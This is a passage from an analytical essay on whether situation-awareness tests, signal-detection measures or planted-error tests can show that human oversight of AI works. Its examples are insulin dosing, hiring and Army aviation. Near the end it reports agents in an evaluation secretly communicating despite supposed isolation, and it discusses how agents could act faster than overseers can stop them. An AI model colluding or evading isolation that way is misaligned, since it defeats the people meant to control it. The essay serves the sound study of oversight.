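The directive is more specific about the machine. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must help operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. This is close to clause (a) of Article 14. But the directive also requires people to use these weapons in accordance with the law of war, which requires knowing something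 about the world, such as whether there are civilians near the target.

Projection matters much more here than it does in the AI Act. Suppose a commander switches on a system that will defend a harbour for six hours. She exercises most of her judgement before anything has happened, so she has to anticipate which ships and aircraft may arrive in that time and how the system will respond to them. If she understood only what the display showed at activation, she would have little of the knowledge her decision depends on.

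### Proposals that use the term

None of the provisions quoted above uses the phrase "situation awareness". Some researchers who write about AI oversight do, but they disagree about what the overseer should be aware of.

The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) has the widest scope. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it, and Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it, so it isn't independent support for her approach. The committee held that people who work with an AI system need to keep track of both the situation and the system. It distinguished transparency, which lets people follow what a system is doing in real time, from explainability, which gives them the reasons for its output afterwards. Only transparency supports situation awareness directly. A doctor who learns on Friday how the pump's software set Tuesday's dose may trust the pump more sensibly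 in future, but the explanation comes too late to help the doctor decide whether to change that dose.

The committee also discussed what an AI system needs to know about the situation and the people it works with. This is at least partly consistent with Endsley's earlier position, since she denied that flight strips could be aware of anything but left open whether things that make decisions independently could be.

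Explainable AI is the attempt to build systems whose behaviour people can understand. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah apply Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to that behaviour, and suggest using users' goals to work out what they need to know, as in a goal-directed task analysis.

For example, a hiring system ranks an applicant 40th out of 200. At the first level, the recruiter knows the ranking. At the second, she knows the reason for it, which might be that the system counted a two-year gap in employment against the applicant. At the third, she can predict that the system will also mark down the next applicant with a gap, or that this one would have come 12th without the gap. These levels are more precise than "properly understand" in Article 14, and a designer could use them to decide what to put on the screen.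 But the recruiter could reach all three without knowing whether the applicant spent those two years looking after a child or would be good at the job.

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), named after Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation, argues that AI is still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it, yet becomes harder to understand as it gets more capable and adaptive. Its limitations and biases are hard to see and can bias people's decisions. When a system communicates in natural language, its reliability is also harder to judge, because fluent answers sound trustworthy whether or not they are right. The paper argues that these problems are likely but reports no new experiment.

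The table divides all three proposals into the same levels. Sanneman and Shah define these levels themselves, but applying them to the other two proposals is an interpretation.

| Proposal | Perceive | Comprehend | Project | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Events, and what the AI is doing | What both mean for the task, and whether the AI can cope | How events will develop, and what the AI will do | Both |
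| Sanneman and Shah | What the AI did or decided | Why, given its goals | What it will do next, or would do if things were different | The AI |
| Endsley (2023) | What the AI is doing or recommending | How far to rely on it, given its limits and biases | When it is likely to fail | Mainly the AI |

Whether a rule requires awareness of the AI or of the situation it acts on could decide whether oversight works. Suppose the insulin pump's sensor reports a blood sugar of 300 milligrams per decilitre when the true figure is 100, which is normal. The system proposes four extra units of insulin, a reasonable correction for this patient at 300. The doctor knows what it proposed and why, and correctly predicts that it would propose two units at 200. She has excellent awareness of the AI at all three levels, but she approves a dose that could put the patient in a coma. A nurse who knows nothing about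 the software, but has just seen that the patient looks well and tests a drop of blood, would catch the mistake.

Awareness of the world isn't enough either, because nobody can test every patient's blood before every dose. The doctor needs to know when the pump is likely to be wrong so she can decide when to test. The National Academies' wider object of awareness is therefore better for oversight, although it gives the overseer more to keep track of.

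If Endsley is right, the knowledge in clause (a) will become harder to acquire as systems improve. One reason is that people will see fewer errors. A doctor who reviews 50 doses a week from a system that makes one error in 20 will see two or three errors a week and soon learn what they look like. If the system improves to one error in 2,000, she will see one about every 40 weeks. Patients will be much safer, but she will need another way to learn how the system fails. The provider may have found hundreds of failures in testing, and showing her those would help her understand the system's limitations more than a general warning that it can make mistakes.

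## Whether awareness measures can show that human oversight of AI works

### A pass mark for oversight

The EU's rules require companies to make informed oversight possible, but they don't require anyone to check what overseers know while they work. A regulator could close this gap by counting an oversight arrangement as adequate only if its overseers reached a set score on an awareness test. The arrangement would include the AI system, its display, the overseers, and their procedures and workload.

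Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes insulin doses, and nurses approve or reject them. The rule might require a score of 80 percent on a freeze probe, with questions drawn from a task analysis. The nurses who will do the job would take the test in a simulator, each supervising as many patients as she will have on the ward. The regulator would have to decide whether every nurse must reach 80 percent or only the group's average. Three nurses who score 95, 95 and 50 average 80, but the one who scored 50 may work the night shift alone.

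"Only if" means that a good score is necessary for adequate oversight but not sufficient, so a hospital that passed would still have to show that its nurses can stop the pump.

Armed forces already set requirements of roughly this kind. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* recommends that if a new system is meant to improve awareness, the requirement state which levels it should improve and how. Testers can then compare scores on the new system with scores on the old equipment. A hospital may have no earlier scores to compare with, because nobody there supervised an AI system before it bought one.

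One advantage of the proposal is that the hospital can run the test before any patient is at risk. The test can also reveal when nurses aren't really overseeing the system. A nurse who approves every dose without looking may have the same training certificate and job title as a careful colleague, but she will do badly when the screen goes blank and someone asks her which patient's blood sugar is falling. The answers can also help locate the problem. If nurses score 85 percent with six patients each and 60 percent with twelve, the workload is probably too high. If they miss the same few questions however many patients they have, the display is more likely to be the cause.

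### How much safety a pass mark buys

Passing an awareness test is weak evidence of safety because awareness correlates only modestly with performance. Suppose nurses detect 60 percent of the system's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between nurses, and both awareness and detection follow bell curves. The hospital tests every nurse's awareness and takes the lowest-scoring fifth off the job. If awareness correlates 0.26 with detection, the average in Bakdash's larger meta-analysis, the remaining nurses will detect about 61.4 percent of errors. Even if the correlation is 0.46, as Endsley found, they will detect only about 62.4 percent.

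A supporter could reply that the pass mark is meant to identify overseers who know almost nothing, not to rank nurses who are all fairly well informed. If detection rises steeply with awareness at first and then levels off, a low pass mark would exclude the dangerous arrangements, and raising it would add little. This is a good argument for a low mark, but someone would have to show that detection follows this pattern for insulin doses and find where it levels off.

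To do that, the hospital would need to measure how many errors its nurses detect. Once it had those figures, it could judge the nurses by them directly, without the pass mark. An awareness test would save work only if one large study established the link and other hospitals then relied on it. This would be risky because the correlation varies so much from one setting to another. A freeze probe is also not obviously cheaper than a test of error detection, since both need a simulator and the nurses' time, and the probe needs a task analysis as well.

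Treating a good awareness score as necessary for effective oversight can also exclude good overseers. For example, a nurse might fail a freeze probe because she looks up readings when she needs them, but still catch most errors.

### Questions without an answer key

Testers can't set a pass mark until they know what an overseer ought to know. A task analysis to establish this relies on experienced operators, and a new AI system has none. Even its designers may be unable to say why it produced a particular output. If a hiring system built on a large neural network ranks an applicant 40th out of 200, testers may not be able to find out for certain why she ranked 40th. Any explanation the system generates may not match the process that produced the ranking.

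Testers can avoid part of this problem by asking people to predict what the system would do, rather than explain why it did something. They might ask a recruiter whether an applicant would reach the top 20 without the two-year gap in her employment, then delete the gap and run the system again. If the system gives different answers to the same input, they can run it a hundred times and ask the recruiter how often she would reach the top 20. These questions have correct answers even if nobody understands the system's reasoning.

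Awareness measures still leave out failures that nobody has found yet. A list of questions for 737 pilots, for example, would have left out the software they had never heard of. Testers can add questions after each incident, but the list will always be somewhat out of date. Also, a recruiter who can perfectly predict how a system will rank candidates may not know whether it is ranking them well.

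### Blame and authority

An awareness score could also be used to blame the overseer after a failure. If a nurse approves a fatal dose, the manufacturer can cite a score of 92 percent to argue that she understood the system and should have stopped it, while a lawyer can use a score of 81 to point out that she barely passed. Dekker objects to prosecutors who treat lost awareness as negligence, and if overseers were certified, those prosecutors could quote a score. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that responsibility for failures sometimes moves from designers and organizations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

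A regulator could reduce this danger by testing an anonymous sample of overseers and treating the result as a measure of the oversight arrangement. If most of them fail, that is evidence of a problem with the display or the workload, not with any one nurse. But an anonymous test can't keep an unprepared nurse off the ward, so the hospital would have to assess individuals separately, and those records could also end up in court. Either way, a nurse's score from March is poor evidence of what she knew on a particular night in June.

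An overseer who knows that a dose is wrong may still be unable to stop it. Gaube and colleagues list awareness as only one part of the capability to intervene, along with authority, skill, willingness to act and coordination with other overseers. The intervention also has to be feasible in the time available. A nurse may need a doctor's permission to reject a dose, or have a target for doses approved per hour. If she recognizes 90 percent of the errors, decides to act on 80 percent of those, and acts in time in 70 percent of those cases, she will stop about half of the errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

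Supporters can answer that the pass mark is only a necessary condition, and that regulators should check authority and time separately. They are right, but companies would be tempted to concentrate on the one requirement with a numerical threshold, because drilling nurses on likely questions costs less than hiring enough of them to check every dose properly.

### A team that passes and misses most errors

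In an invented example, twenty nurses supervise the insulin system in a simulator. Together they handle 1,000 proposed doses. In 50 of these, the testers cause an error by making the glucose sensor give a false reading. The pump delivers each dose after two minutes unless a nurse rejects it. In separate runs that are halted for the awareness test, the nurses average 88 percent, above the pass mark of 80.

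The hospital then tries warning the nurses that the system makes more mistakes than they think. Later, it withdraws the warning and tries adding a second sensor's reading to the display.

| | Original arrangement | After the warning | With the second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness score | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Faulty doses rejected, out of 50 | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Sound doses rejected, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | 95 (10%) | 19 (2%) |
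| Correct decisions overall | 95.1% | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| Median time to reject a faulty dose | 110 seconds | 110 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Faulty doses rejected in time | 12 (24%) | 21 (42%) | 32 (64%) |

In the original arrangement, the nurses pass the awareness test but miss 30 of the 50 faulty doses, and eight of their 20 rejections come too late. These failures are hard to see from the overall accuracy of 95.1 percent, because a nurse who approved every dose without looking would be right 95 percent of the time.

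The awareness score hides it for a similar reason. Only one dose in 20 is faulty, so when testers halt the simulation at a random moment, the system will usually be working well. A nurse who understood everything about the sound doses and nothing about the faulty ones could score 95 percent. The questions may also be about the display instead of the patient. If a faulty sensor reads 300, a nurse who answers "300" is then marked correct, although the patient's blood sugar is 100. Testers could fix both problems by halting the simulation during a fault and asking about the patient. Their awareness test would then be much closer to a test of whether nurses notice errors.

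The detection rate should also be considered alongside the false alarms. After the warning, the nurses reject far more faulty doses but also five times as many correct ones, so they may not be any better at telling the two apart.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell faulty cases from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily she calls a case faulty. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory applies wherever people judge from noisy evidence, as when a doctor decides whether a test result indicates disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study what helps overseers detect an AI system's errors.

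To calculate sensitivity, a researcher converts the two rejection rates into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the position for sound doses from the position for faulty ones. A rate of 40 percent is 0.25 standard deviations below the middle, and 2 percent is 2.05 below, so the nurses' original sensitivity is 1.80 (−0.25 + 2.05). It is 1.81 after the warning and 2.58 with the second sensor. Response bias is minus half the sum of the two positions, and a higher figure means a greater inclination to approve. It falls from 1.15 to 0.38 after the warning. The warning therefore made the nurses more suspicious without improving their ability to tell faulty doses from sound ones, which the second sensor did improve. These calculations assume that the evidence for sound and faulty doses follows two bell curves with equal spread, which testers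 should check.

A change in bias may still be worthwhile. The warning leads to nine more timely rejections of faulty doses and 76 more needless rejections. It therefore reduces overall harm if a faulty dose is more than about eight times as harmful as a needless rejection, which is easily possible with insulin.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that oversee another system. They accept or reject that system's recommendation, which comes with a record of the steps supposedly behind it. If an elaborate record changes their accuracy, it may have changed how well they detect errors or how willing they are to reject. Accuracy alone can't show which, and the two call for different remedies. The study concludes that such records shift the models' willingness to reject. This isn't evidence about people, but a nurse who reads a confidently worded page of reasoning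 under each dose might react similarly, and researchers could test that with the same calculation.

### Planting errors

Most people who write about oversight define success by results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In a paper on automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A test with planted errors is closer to these definitions than a test of awareness. Langer and colleagues describe such a test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

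Testing overseers with planted errors requires no theory of what they should know. If a nurse catches nearly every faulty dose and rejects few correct ones, a regulator doesn't need to know whether she could have recited the readings. Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether the threat she caught was real or planted. A hospital that planted errors in real work would need a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, so it might prefer to use a simulator.

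Such a test matters because overseers may miss errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on whether people catch automated systems' errors as mixed. It also notes the irony that companies often introduce AI to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee it. An overseer can also introduce an error by replacing a sound dose with a bad one, which is another reason to count false alarms.

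Somebody has to choose which errors to plant, and overseers who catch false sensor readings may miss a patient's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. To test whether overseers notice unfairness, somebody also has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker stress. Suppose 50 of 100 younger applicants for a job are qualified, and 30 of 100 older ones. A system that selects exactly the qualified people is fair by one standard, because every qualified applicant has the same chance, but unfair by another, because it selects 50 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older. Testers can't score a recruiter who flags this system as unfair until they have chosen a standard, so planted errors face an objection similar to the one that nobody knows what overseers ought to know.

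It is harder to test whether people catch rare errors. To be 95 percent confident that a nurse detects at least 90 percent of a certain kind of error, testers would need to see her catch 29 out of 29. If the system makes one such error in 2,000 doses, 29 errors would take about 58,000 doses. Testers therefore have to plant errors much more often than they occur, which probably makes people look better at catching them than they are. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. The detection rate in a short test with many errors is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate in ordinary work.

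Langer and colleagues worry mainly about cost. Such tests require people trained in running experiments, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A software update or a few new staff might make the old results unreliable. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist leaves doubt. This would save small companies some money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have done by passing the original team of nurses.

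### What awareness scores can add

A detection rate of 40 percent shows that something is wrong with the nurses' oversight, but not what. An awareness measure can help find the cause. In some runs, testers could halt the simulation a minute after planting an error and ask each nurse whether the patient needs the dose. If most nurses know that he doesn't, but most let such doses through in runs without halts, the hospital should look at their authority, targets and available time. If most don't know, it should look at the display. Testers should keep the two kinds of run separate, because asking about a dose also hints that something may be wrong with it.

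Awareness might also help overseers catch kinds of error that nobody planted. A nurse who keeps track of how each patient is doing may notice a bad dose whatever caused it, while one who has learned the signs of a faulty sensor may notice nothing else. Researchers could test this by planting four kinds of error and measuring each nurse's detection rate on three of them. If awareness scores and that rate together predict who catches the fourth kind better than the rate alone, the scores add information that the rate lacks. If they don't, a regulator could leave the scores out of the pass mark and use them only for diagnosis.

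Awareness measures may matter most where an overseer has to take over from the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish such handovers from error detection and say that a safe handover requires sufficient awareness. When a system that has been managing a patient overnight stops working, the nurse has to take over his care rather than reject a faulty dose, so she needs to know what the system gave him, when, and what he will need next. Testers could still measure how well she copes, but a long task can go wrong in many ways, and asking her what she knows at the handover would help them find out why it did.

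Tracking awareness continuously on a real ward would be harder, since nobody can blank the screens. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (2023), Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues tried to estimate it from what people did during a task. Fifteen participants steered a simulated spacecraft towards a station and called out each unit of distance and every tenth of the fuel they used. The share of calls they made on time did not accurately capture their awareness by itself, but models that added information about the task and the person did well. These models predicted answers to SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness, so a hospital that used this method would be estimating how aware its nurses would say they were.

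### Twenty-four Army aviators

The best way to compare awareness scores with error detection is to measure both in the same people. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this in an experiment for the US Army. Twenty-four qualified military aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer. They pressed buttons when lights came on, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on a target, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Adaptive automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the pilot had too much to do, and give it back when the pilot had too little.

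Each pilot worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. In two, the system suggested a change and the pilot decided. In the other two, it switched tasks without asking. Within each pair, one display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds the system used, and the other showed only the switches. SAGAT measured awareness on a scale from 0 to 1 during halts in the task.

| Display | Who switched the automation | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Communications score |
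|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pilot | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 62 |
| Basic | System | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 48 |
| Detailed | Pilot | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 77 |
| Detailed | System | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 41 |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the basic display gave pilots better comprehension and projection, and they recommended it as the default, with the pilot controlling the switching. Average comprehension was better with the basic display, but average projection was worse, at 0.29 compared with 0.63 for the detailed display. They may have misread the formula they used to separate the two displays, which combined the awareness measures. The basic display got higher totals, but projection had a negative weight, so higher totals went with lower projection. They also wrote that the detailed display made pilots worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights, although both average scores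 were better with it, one slightly and the other clearly.

If the Army had set a single pass mark of 0.60 for the average of the three levels, it would have missed a large difference in performance. Both conditions with the detailed display would have passed, both averaging about 0.65, but pilots scored 77 on the communications task when they controlled the switching and 41 when the system did. This isn't a fair test of awareness in general, because control of the switching made a significant difference only on communications, one of four tasks. Scores on the tracking task stayed between 79 and 80. Pilots in control could also choose when to hand over the radio, which might have helped them regardless of what they knew.

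The separate scores also need careful interpretation. One comprehension question asked which tasks the automation had handled in the previous round. A pilot who had flipped the switches himself would have remembered this more easily, so some of the benefit of leaving him in control may come from the choice of question. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload, which has little to do with supervising automation.

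Vogl and colleagues deliberately set the automation to perform at about 80 percent on most tasks, and when it entered the wrong radio channel the pilots heard static. They could have recorded which pilots noticed the errors and how quickly they reacted, but instead they scored awareness, workload, trust and task performance. They also counted less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of trust. But someone who looks less at a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time could miss its errors.

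A follow-up could use the same equipment. Researchers would let pilots take back any task and record how often and how soon they did so after an error, as well as how often they took over from automation that was working properly. They could check whether pilots with higher awareness scores caught more errors, and whether the detailed display made pilots better at telling faulty automation from working automation or only made them more suspicious. Twenty-four people would be enough to detect a large effect of the display, but not to establish a correlation of 0.26.

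### When one person can't follow it all

These tests assume that one person could know enough to oversee the system. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all, so a freeze probe on their contents would show only that nobody had read them.

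A regulator could test a team's awareness instead, as supporters of distributed situation awareness might prefer. Twenty people could read all the messages in less than a week, but each would see only a twentieth of them, and each person's part of a plan spread over several hundred messages might look harmless. Team members can also leave problems to each other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they worked through a hiring system with two official overseers.

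Planted errors are easier to adapt to oversight of AI agents than awareness questions are. Testers could have a few dozen agents in a closed simulation start working towards something forbidden, and measure how long the organization takes to stop them. The test would work whether a person, an automatic alarm or both noticed the problem first. If the agents can do damage in ten minutes and the best team takes an hour to stop them, better displays and training might narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it.

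Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and suggest that such systems may also need limits built in before anyone uses them. These limits might cut off the agents' access to each other or to the internet. An overseer would then have fewer things to be aware of, and a test would check whether the limits hold when nobody is watching.
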